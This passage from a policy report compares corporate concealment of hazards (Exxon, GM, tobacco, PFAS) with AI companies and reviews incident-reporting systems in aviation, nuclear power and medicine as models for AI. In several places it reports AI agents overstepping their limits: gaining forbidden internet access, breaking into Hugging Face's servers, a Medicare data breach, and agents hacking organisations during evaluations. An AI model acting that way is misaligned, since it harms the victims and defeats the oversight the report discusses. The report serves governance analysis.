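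Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, or up to the projection's last year if that came sooner. A projection passed if its rate of warming matched the observed rate within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63%. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. Twelve of the 16 projections passed a second test, which allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent models of the time.

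They also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error from assuming no warming at all).

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming a constant temperature scores zero. Projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72% for warming over time, while the forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

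Exxon's scientists published some of their accurate projections, and five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers. The case that the company concealed the risk therefore depends on what its leaders told the public, rather than on the projections themselves. In 2000, for example, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. Journalists published the internal memos in 2015, 38 years after the earliest projection.

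ExxonMobil says that people who accuse it of having known about climate change are wrong in their conclusions. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, but the case did not decide whether it had misled the public about the science. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies and have supported divestment campaigns, but anyone can check their results by repeating the calculations.

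### The General Motors ignition switch

By 2005 engineers at General Motors (GM) knew that the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar small cars could slip out of position and stall the engine while the car was moving. GM classed this as an inconvenience and sent dealers a bulletin advising drivers to take heavy items off their key rings. Its engineers had missed, or had not followed up, the fact that the airbags would not inflate in a crash if the ignition was off.

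In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later investigated the crashes couldn't see why newer cars had fewer of them. The change came to light in 2013, when an expert hired by the family of Brooke Melton, a Georgia woman killed in a Cobalt, took old and new switches apart. GM began its recall in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

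GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He described a company where many people knew part of the problem and nobody took responsibility for all of it. Some employees told him they had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. A 2008 training presentation advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

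In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and admitted that it had failed to disclose the ignition switch defect to its regulator for about 20 months, from spring 2012 to February 2014. Drivers faced the same danger in the years before, but GM's conduct then looks more like a failure to put the evidence together than concealment.

| Case | Early internal evidence | Internal record reached outsiders | Gap |
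|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953 | 1994 | 41 years |
| Asbestos | 1935 | 1977 | 42 years |
| PFAS | 1961 | By 2001 | 40 years |
| Exxon | 1977 | 2015 | 38 years |
| GM | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years |

In the tobacco, asbestos and Exxon cases, independent scientists had published much of the evidence long before the companies' internal files became public. For about 40 years, the public lacked proof of what the companies believed. In the PFAS and ignition switch cases, outsiders also lacked the basic facts about the hazard.

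### What the industries had in common

In 2010 Jenny White and Lisa Bero studied documents from five industries, including tobacco, lead and pharmaceuticals, and sorted the companies' methods into six groups. The companies shaped research questions, published favourable studies, suppressed unfavourable ones, distorted public discussion, influenced scientific standards, and took favourable findings directly to decision makers. Gaber and colleagues applied the same six groups to the PFAS industry and found evidence of four.

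Legg and colleagues extended the list by reviewing 68 publications on eight industries, from alcohol to fossil fuels. They found 19 strategies. The tobacco industry had used all of them and the gambling industry 10, though where a strategy is missing, it may only be that nobody has looked for it. All eight industries had funded "safe" research and suppressed or controlled the reporting of unfavourable results.

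Some of the strategies are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary scientific caution. The tobacco industry campaigned for authorities to disregard any study that did not show at least a doubling of risk. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so under this rule even a well-conducted study could not have justified protecting people from it.

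Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries with a pesticide maker and a think tank that disputed climate science. They counted 28 tactics, five of which all five groups had used:

- attacking the design of unfavourable studies
- recruiting reputable defenders
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing governments

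Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five tactics are the most effective, but their evidence shows only that the tactics are common. To find out which ones work, they would also have needed to study campaigns that failed. They warn that some items on their list can be innocent. Honest campaigners exaggerate too, and a scientific society can hold a one-sided conference without meaning to mislead anyone. They consider suppressing information much stronger evidence of deceit.

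### The tactics applied to AI

The table compares six of the tactics with the closest AI case for each. A match means the same kind of conduct, not the same amount of harm.

| Tactic | Earlier example | Closest AI case | Grade of evidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding internal findings | DuPont's studies of C8 | OpenAI's silence about its agents on DseWiki | Silence admitted; how long it knew comes from unnamed sources | Partly |
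| Funding friendly research | Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Technology companies' grants to universities | Grants documented; distortion alleged only | Partly |
| Manufacturing doubt | "Doubt is our product" | Y Combinator's false claim that SB 1047 could jail developers for failing to foresee misuse | Documented, but about a bill, not a hazard | No |
| Silencing insiders | Philip Morris's closure of a nicotine laboratory | OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 | Admitted and documented | Yes |
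| Delaying notice | GM's ignition switch | OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach | Delay admitted; intent to hide it not shown | Partly |
| Weakening rules | Tobacco's voluntary agreements | Campaigns against SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | Lobbying documented; bad faith alleged only | Partly |

The clearest similarity is in how companies treated insiders. When a Philip Morris scientist found that rats could become addicted to nicotine, the company told him to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish, according to Legg and colleagues. OpenAI's exit terms could also stop former employees who knew about a risk from talking about it. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the first press report, while the cigarette companies kept fighting disclosure for years.

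Comparing OpenAI's silence about the wiki to DuPont's is harsh. DuPont had a legal duty to report substantial risks but withheld its findings for decades. OpenAI had no clear duty to report the wiki, and the public learned about it within about 100 days, although not from OpenAI.

The short delays in AI are only partly reassuring. AI companies are too young to have concealed a hazard for 40 years, and outsiders can measure the delay only for incidents that have become public. A list of known asbestos scandals drawn up in 1940 would also have shown short delays.

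Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that large technology companies use research grants much as tobacco companies did. They say these grants give a company a responsible public image, influence universities' events and decisions, steer the questions scientists ask, and help the company find sympathetic academics. They want universities to discuss what conditions should come with the money.

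One objection is that similar funding patterns can have different purposes. Computer science departments have ordinary reasons to work with the companies that own the largest computers, and companies that want better software have ordinary reasons to pay for research. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, by contrast, existed because its sponsors needed an answer to the cancer studies. Company support also doesn't guarantee favorable findings. METR and Redwood accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but published a more damaging account of the agents' motives than OpenAI's own.

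This objection weakens Abdalla and Abdalla's argument about research questions less than it weakens their other arguments. A grant can change which subjects people study without changing anyone's conclusions, as happened with the work on "nervous tension". Showing that this has happened in AI safety would take evidence about projects that researchers dropped or never proposed, which is very hard to collect.

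Lobbying is the tactic that honest and dishonest companies are most likely to share. American law protects attempts to persuade legislators, but as the D.C. Circuit noted, the protection doesn't extend to petitions based on fraud or deliberate misrepresentation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes written evidence of the tobacco industry's bad faith. A 1989 planning document, written for a major British-based tobacco company, shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements didn't work. The industry promoted them anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

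AI developers have also made voluntary promises while opposing particular laws, and the tobacco record is a good reason to check whether they keep those promises. But no comparable planning document from an AI company has become public, and several have supported binding rules, including some that expose them to fines.

### Public warnings and private silence

The strongest objection to the tobacco comparison is that AI companies announce the danger themselves. In 1954, the cigarette makers told 43 million newspaper readers that they believed their product was harmless, and none of them warned of serious danger or asked for compulsory testing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, and OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

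But a company can warn about a danger in general and stay silent about a particular event, as OpenAI did with DseWiki. The older cases also mix disclosure with concealment. Exxon's scientists published accurate climate projections in journals while its executives told the public that the science was too uncertain. In its bulletin, GM told dealers about stalling engines but not about airbags.

General warnings can protect a company from lawsuits. Congress has required a health warning on American cigarette packets since 1966. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law barred smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in later advertising, although they could still sue for fraud. The risk factors in a prospectus can offer a similar defence against investors' claims.

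The objection does succeed against one part of the comparison, manufactured doubt, which Goldberg and Vandenberg define as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts and empirical evidence". By the 1960s, the link between smoking and lung cancer was a knowable fact. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe isn't yet knowable, and experts disagree about it in good faith, so a developer who plays down that risk may believe what they say. But whether an agent broke into a server in June is a knowable fact, and a company that misrepresented it couldn't defend itself by citing good-faith disagreement.

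### Closed archives

In 1975, a critic who claimed that cigarette companies privately accepted what they publicly denied had hardly any documents to cite. A careful reader would have had to treat the claim as unproven, but it was correct, and the proof was in the companies' files. Weak evidence against AI companies today therefore doesn't settle whether they are concealing risks, because a company that hides nothing and one that hides things well look the same from outside.

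In the Philip Morris case, the D.C. Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a statement to decide whether the company meant to deceive. Direct proof of intent is rare, so the court allows it to be inferred from circumstantial evidence, including a pattern of company research that points to one conclusion. Settling the same question for a system card would take documents showing who approved a sentence and which test results they had seen.

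Outsiders studying AI companies have the almost 100 pages that Australia's government released, the documents that Meta's staff gave Congress, and a few other collections. That is far less than the 14 million documents on the tobacco industry, but Gaber and colleagues needed only 39 documents to reconstruct what DuPont and 3M knew. A similarly small set of the right documents could be enough for an AI company, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some public if the two sides get as far as exchanging evidence.

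Companies can also avoid creating evidence. Legg and colleagues report that lawyers advised British American Tobacco not to do research in countries whose courts might help plaintiffs, and that companies limited internal communication to hide what they knew. The closest AI-era parallel is Meta's advice to its researchers on lawyers and wording. However, AI systems generate detailed logs as they work, even when staff are careful about their wording. If a court obtains those logs, it may learn more about what an AI agent did than any court could learn about what happened in a 1950s laboratory.

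### A biased sample

People remember tobacco, asbestos and PFAS because somebody found the concealment. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their five cases because each was already well documented, and they acknowledge that legal discovery was essential to building the case studies. Legg and colleagues searched for publications about companies influencing science, so companies that behaved well had little chance of appearing in their results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disinformation Playbook*, a campaigning guide to such tactics, says that only a small minority of companies use them.

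Acting like a tobacco company, for example by lobbying against regulation, is weak evidence that an AI company is hiding something if most honest industries do the same. Suppose that 10 of 100 industries with a possible hazard conceal it, and that all 10 lobby against regulation, as do 72 of the 90 honest ones (80%). Then 10 of the 82 industries that lobby are concealing a hazard, or 12%, compared with 10% of all 100 industries.

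Now suppose that half of the concealing industries and 5% of the honest ones threaten employees' savings to stop them from talking. Then 5 concealing industries and 4.5 honest ones make such threats, so an industry that makes them has a 53% chance of concealing a hazard.

The figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody has catalogued what honest industries did in the same way. But the method shows why a long list of shared tactics can be weaker evidence of concealment than one unusual tactic. OpenAI's exit agreements should raise more suspicion than its lobbying, although we can't tell from them what, if anything, the company was hiding. The sample also leaves out any concealment that was never discovered, which biases it in the other direction.

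### Why PFAS is a closer comparison

AI resembles the PFAS case more closely than it resembles tobacco, the comparison most critics choose. Anyone could buy a cigarette and study it, so the tobacco industry had to dispute what independent scientists found. DuPont and 3M could mostly keep quiet because outsiders had little to study. Gaber and colleagues note that until at least 1990 researchers couldn't buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical through the body, which may have held back independent work.

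Researchers who want to study an unreleased AI model have the same difficulty. Even the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack couldn't query the main model involved. A company in that position has little need to manufacture doubt, because outsiders have no findings for it to dispute.

People harmed by AI can sometimes discover the harm more easily than DuPont's neighbours, who couldn't see or taste the C8 in their drinking water. A break-in can leave records on the victim's own server, as it did at Hugging Face. However, Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI.

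## How other industries came to report hazards, and what AI lacks

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses, including their own, to a government agency. They usually file more than 10,000 reports a month. Nuclear operators, chemical companies and medical researchers also report on themselves, under quite different rules. Researchers have measured how well several of those rules work.

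### Aviation: a recipient that can't punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

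The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a form. The pilot's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
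2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It passes those reports to the authorities with the names left in.
3. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff then delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.
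5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they reported it in time.

The waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must have reported within ten days. Because that deadline can pass before a pilot learns whether the FAA has noticed, reporting every slip is an easy precaution.

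NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and found that ASRS had revealed hazards that no other source had. They credit its confidentiality, its limits on punishment and the FAA's early work to win the industry's support.

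The design alone doesn't guarantee success. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

Someone also has to act on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents, said in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there but did not analyse it properly or act in time. The board also heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

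### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

Instead of waiting for reports, INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching people work and reading records. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive. The chief executives see one another's ratings at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad one costs the company money. INPO also sends its members the lessons from failures and near misses at other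 plants.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees recounts how INPO put pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that peer pressure works partly because it is backed by a regulator that can close a plant.

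By the industry's own figures, unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Some of the credit belongs to the regulator, which tightened its rules over the same years. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with the members. INPO also keeps its ratings secret, so the public can't judge individual plants. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the regulator could withhold the INPO reports it had received.

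### The Toxics Release Inventory: compulsory public figures

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to make information about toxic chemicals public. A factory above a certain size that uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of it went into the air, water and land. The agency publishes the figures for each factory.

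The first figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) examined 436 listed companies and found that they lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Investors had evidently learned something new. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

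Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, but the law lets factories estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the reported figures with readings from the agency's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings.

They also checked the first digits of the figures. In many naturally varied sets of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The monitor readings broadly followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurate numbers. The test can't show whether those factories misreported deliberately or estimated carelessly.

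### Clinical trials: a register of tests

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes the two good ones can make a useless drug look effective. Trial registration reveals that the other eight exist. Under American law, the organisation responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, stating what the trial will measure. It must normally report the results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Anyone can then look up a trial and see whether its results are missing.

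In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Only 41% had reported on time, and 36% had not reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they have staff whose job is to meet regulatory deadlines.

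Even this poorly enforced register may have improved the evidence. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, but in only 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Researchers who declare their main outcome in advance can't easily switch to a more flattering one, although other changes in research practice may explain part of the difference.

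### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association also responded to Bhopal, launching Responsible Care in 1988. The programme required members to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. In the programme's early years, the association neither had outsiders check whether members followed the codes nor punished those that didn't.

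In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the TRI figures to compare members with other chemical companies, which nobody could have done without compulsory reporting. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, which suggests that some valued the programme's reputation more than its discipline.

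Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. The voluntary programme seems to have reduced the harm that members already had a reason to prevent.

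### Five conditions for honest reporting

The table compares the five systems on conditions that could explain their different results.

| System | Fixed definition of what to report | Recipient separate from the punisher | Cost of silence | Checking | Lessons shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No, any safety concern qualifies | Yes | Loss of the penalty waiver | Little | With everyone |
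| INPO | Yes, detailed standards | Yes | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | Regular inspections | Among members |
| TRI | Yes, listed chemicals and amounts | No | Fines | Weak | Figures are public |
| Trial registration | Yes | Partly, since different agencies run the register and impose fines | Fines in law, none collected by 2020 | Anyone can spot a missing result | Results are public |
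| Responsible Care, early years | Only broad codes | Yes | None | None by outsiders | Among members |

The failures fit the five conditions fairly well, though five cases can't prove that every condition is necessary. The trial register had a precise duty to report and public checking, but in practice those who didn't report faced no consequences. TRI had fines but little checking, and some of its figures were unreliable. Responsible Care had neither fines nor checking.

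Having someone other than the enforcing agency receive reports matters most when people must admit to breaking a rule. A factory's emissions may be legal, so the agency that enforces pollution rules can also collect the figures, but a pilot who has broken a rule will be much less willing to tell the agency that can suspend their licence. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems are meant both to teach and to punish, because each purpose calls for a different design.

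Definitions matter most when reporting is compulsory, because companies can exploit gaps in them. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### AI reporting against the five conditions

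AI has no agreed definition of an incident. The state laws, the federal guidance of October 2026 and OpenAI's own framework each define it differently. Public databases of AI incidents also differ in their definitions and methods, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). An outsider who finds a problem has to choose among separate reporting forms run by OpenAI, the research organisation MITRE, Mozilla and others, which *FLARE-AI* (2026) catalogues.

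AI developers often report to the same body that can punish them. In Europe they report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission can fine them. California's emergency office can't sue a developer, but it may pass reports to the attorney general, who can. The federal guidance is closer to the aviation model because it calls for voluntary reports of incidents and near misses to the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, neither of which regulates AI companies. But the guidance isn't law, so it can't guarantee that a company that reports will avoid a fine or lawsuit.

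A developer faces a penalty for staying silent only when the law requires a report, and California officials judged that even the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold. Europe's rules cover more incidents and carry larger fines. A developer that reports early in California or Europe is not guaranteed a reduced penalty, as a pilot would be.

Until Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, outside checks depend mostly on developers inviting auditors. Developers could borrow a cheaper method from medicine and register each major dangerous-capability test before running it. Outsiders would then know about the test, so a company that got a bad result couldn't pretend it had never run one. The register would have to be limited to a short list of important tests, because developers run far too many informal ones to record them all. It would also need fines for noncompliance that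 are actually collected.

AI resembles aviation in 1974 in how companies share lessons. GovAI points out that the European rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that it was unclear how they were carrying out the agreement.

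Lawyers may make sharing harder. The law firm's commentary in National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings can stay privileged. This is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but rivals can't learn from findings that are kept confidential.

A reporting channel would not have fixed everything that went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. About six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent get forbidden internet access. Unlike the warning from the near miss at Dulles before the TWA crash, this one was already inside the company that needed it. OpenAI's failure to act on it is closer to the FAA's failure before the 2025 collision.

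### Proposals for an AI incident body

Several proposals would separate learning from incidents from punishment for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart, as aviation does. It warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes compulsory reports for some incidents, voluntary reports for others, a channel for reports from the public and an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases.

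GovAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses, including those in training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. It also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, and for follow-up to ensure they fix what failed. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests testing a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes combining a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

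A broad safe harbour could leave injured people without a remedy, and a company might report an incident mainly to gain protection. ASRS avoids this by excluding crimes and accidents from protection. A reporting system for AI could do the same by protecting reports of near misses and minor incidents while leaving companies fully liable when someone gets hurt. Most of the lessons would still come from near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

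On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They wanted the registry to become public eventually, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

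Governments have started on smaller projects. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and set up a community where organisations share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These efforts could produce a working reporting channel, but a process run from the White House would be closer to politics than one run by NASA.

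Australia is going further after the Medicare breach. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and will create an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The government will also consider a duty to report incidents promptly and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The offence could make companies more careful, but it would also give their lawyers a strong reason to resist candid reporting. Australia would need to decide whether prosecutors could use what a company reported.

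*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What doesn't transfer to AI

Nuclear operators depended on one another's safety, and in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. A company had little to lose by helping another fix its reactor, and doing so protected its own licence. Airlines do compete, but a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. An AI developer may lose public trust after a rival's accident, but it may also win the rival's customers. Details of how a model failed can reveal how the company trained it, so a developer risks more by sharing them than a nuclear operator does by reporting a faulty valve.

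After the Hugging Face attack, politicians called for rules that would bind every AI developer, and a worse accident might stop training runs across the industry. If developers come to expect that, they will have the same reason to inspect one another as nuclear companies had after Three Mile Island. They would still need a regulator that could shut down a company that ignored the inspectors.

The FAA can offer leniency to pilots who report hazards because it has the power to suspend their certificates. AI engineers hold no such licence. Their main fear is that their employer will dismiss or sue them, which NASA's receipt would not prevent, so a confidential channel for AI staff would have to protect their jobs. The FAA also runs some reporting programmes with labour unions, and Wei and Heim note that unions are almost absent from the AI industry.

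Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI. When a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude, removing the name hides that pilot among many thousands. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of a major incident would often identify the developer, and sometimes the team.

AI incidents also have no agreed unit. Airlines can count accidents per million flights, and nuclear operators can count shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. The roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face intrusion could count as one incident or as thousands. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found three hacked organisations, or one per 47,000 runs, but a run could be a short exercise or days of work by an agent with many tools. Until developers agree on what to count and what to divide it by, a rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become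 more dangerous, that companies are using them more, or that people have become more willing to report.
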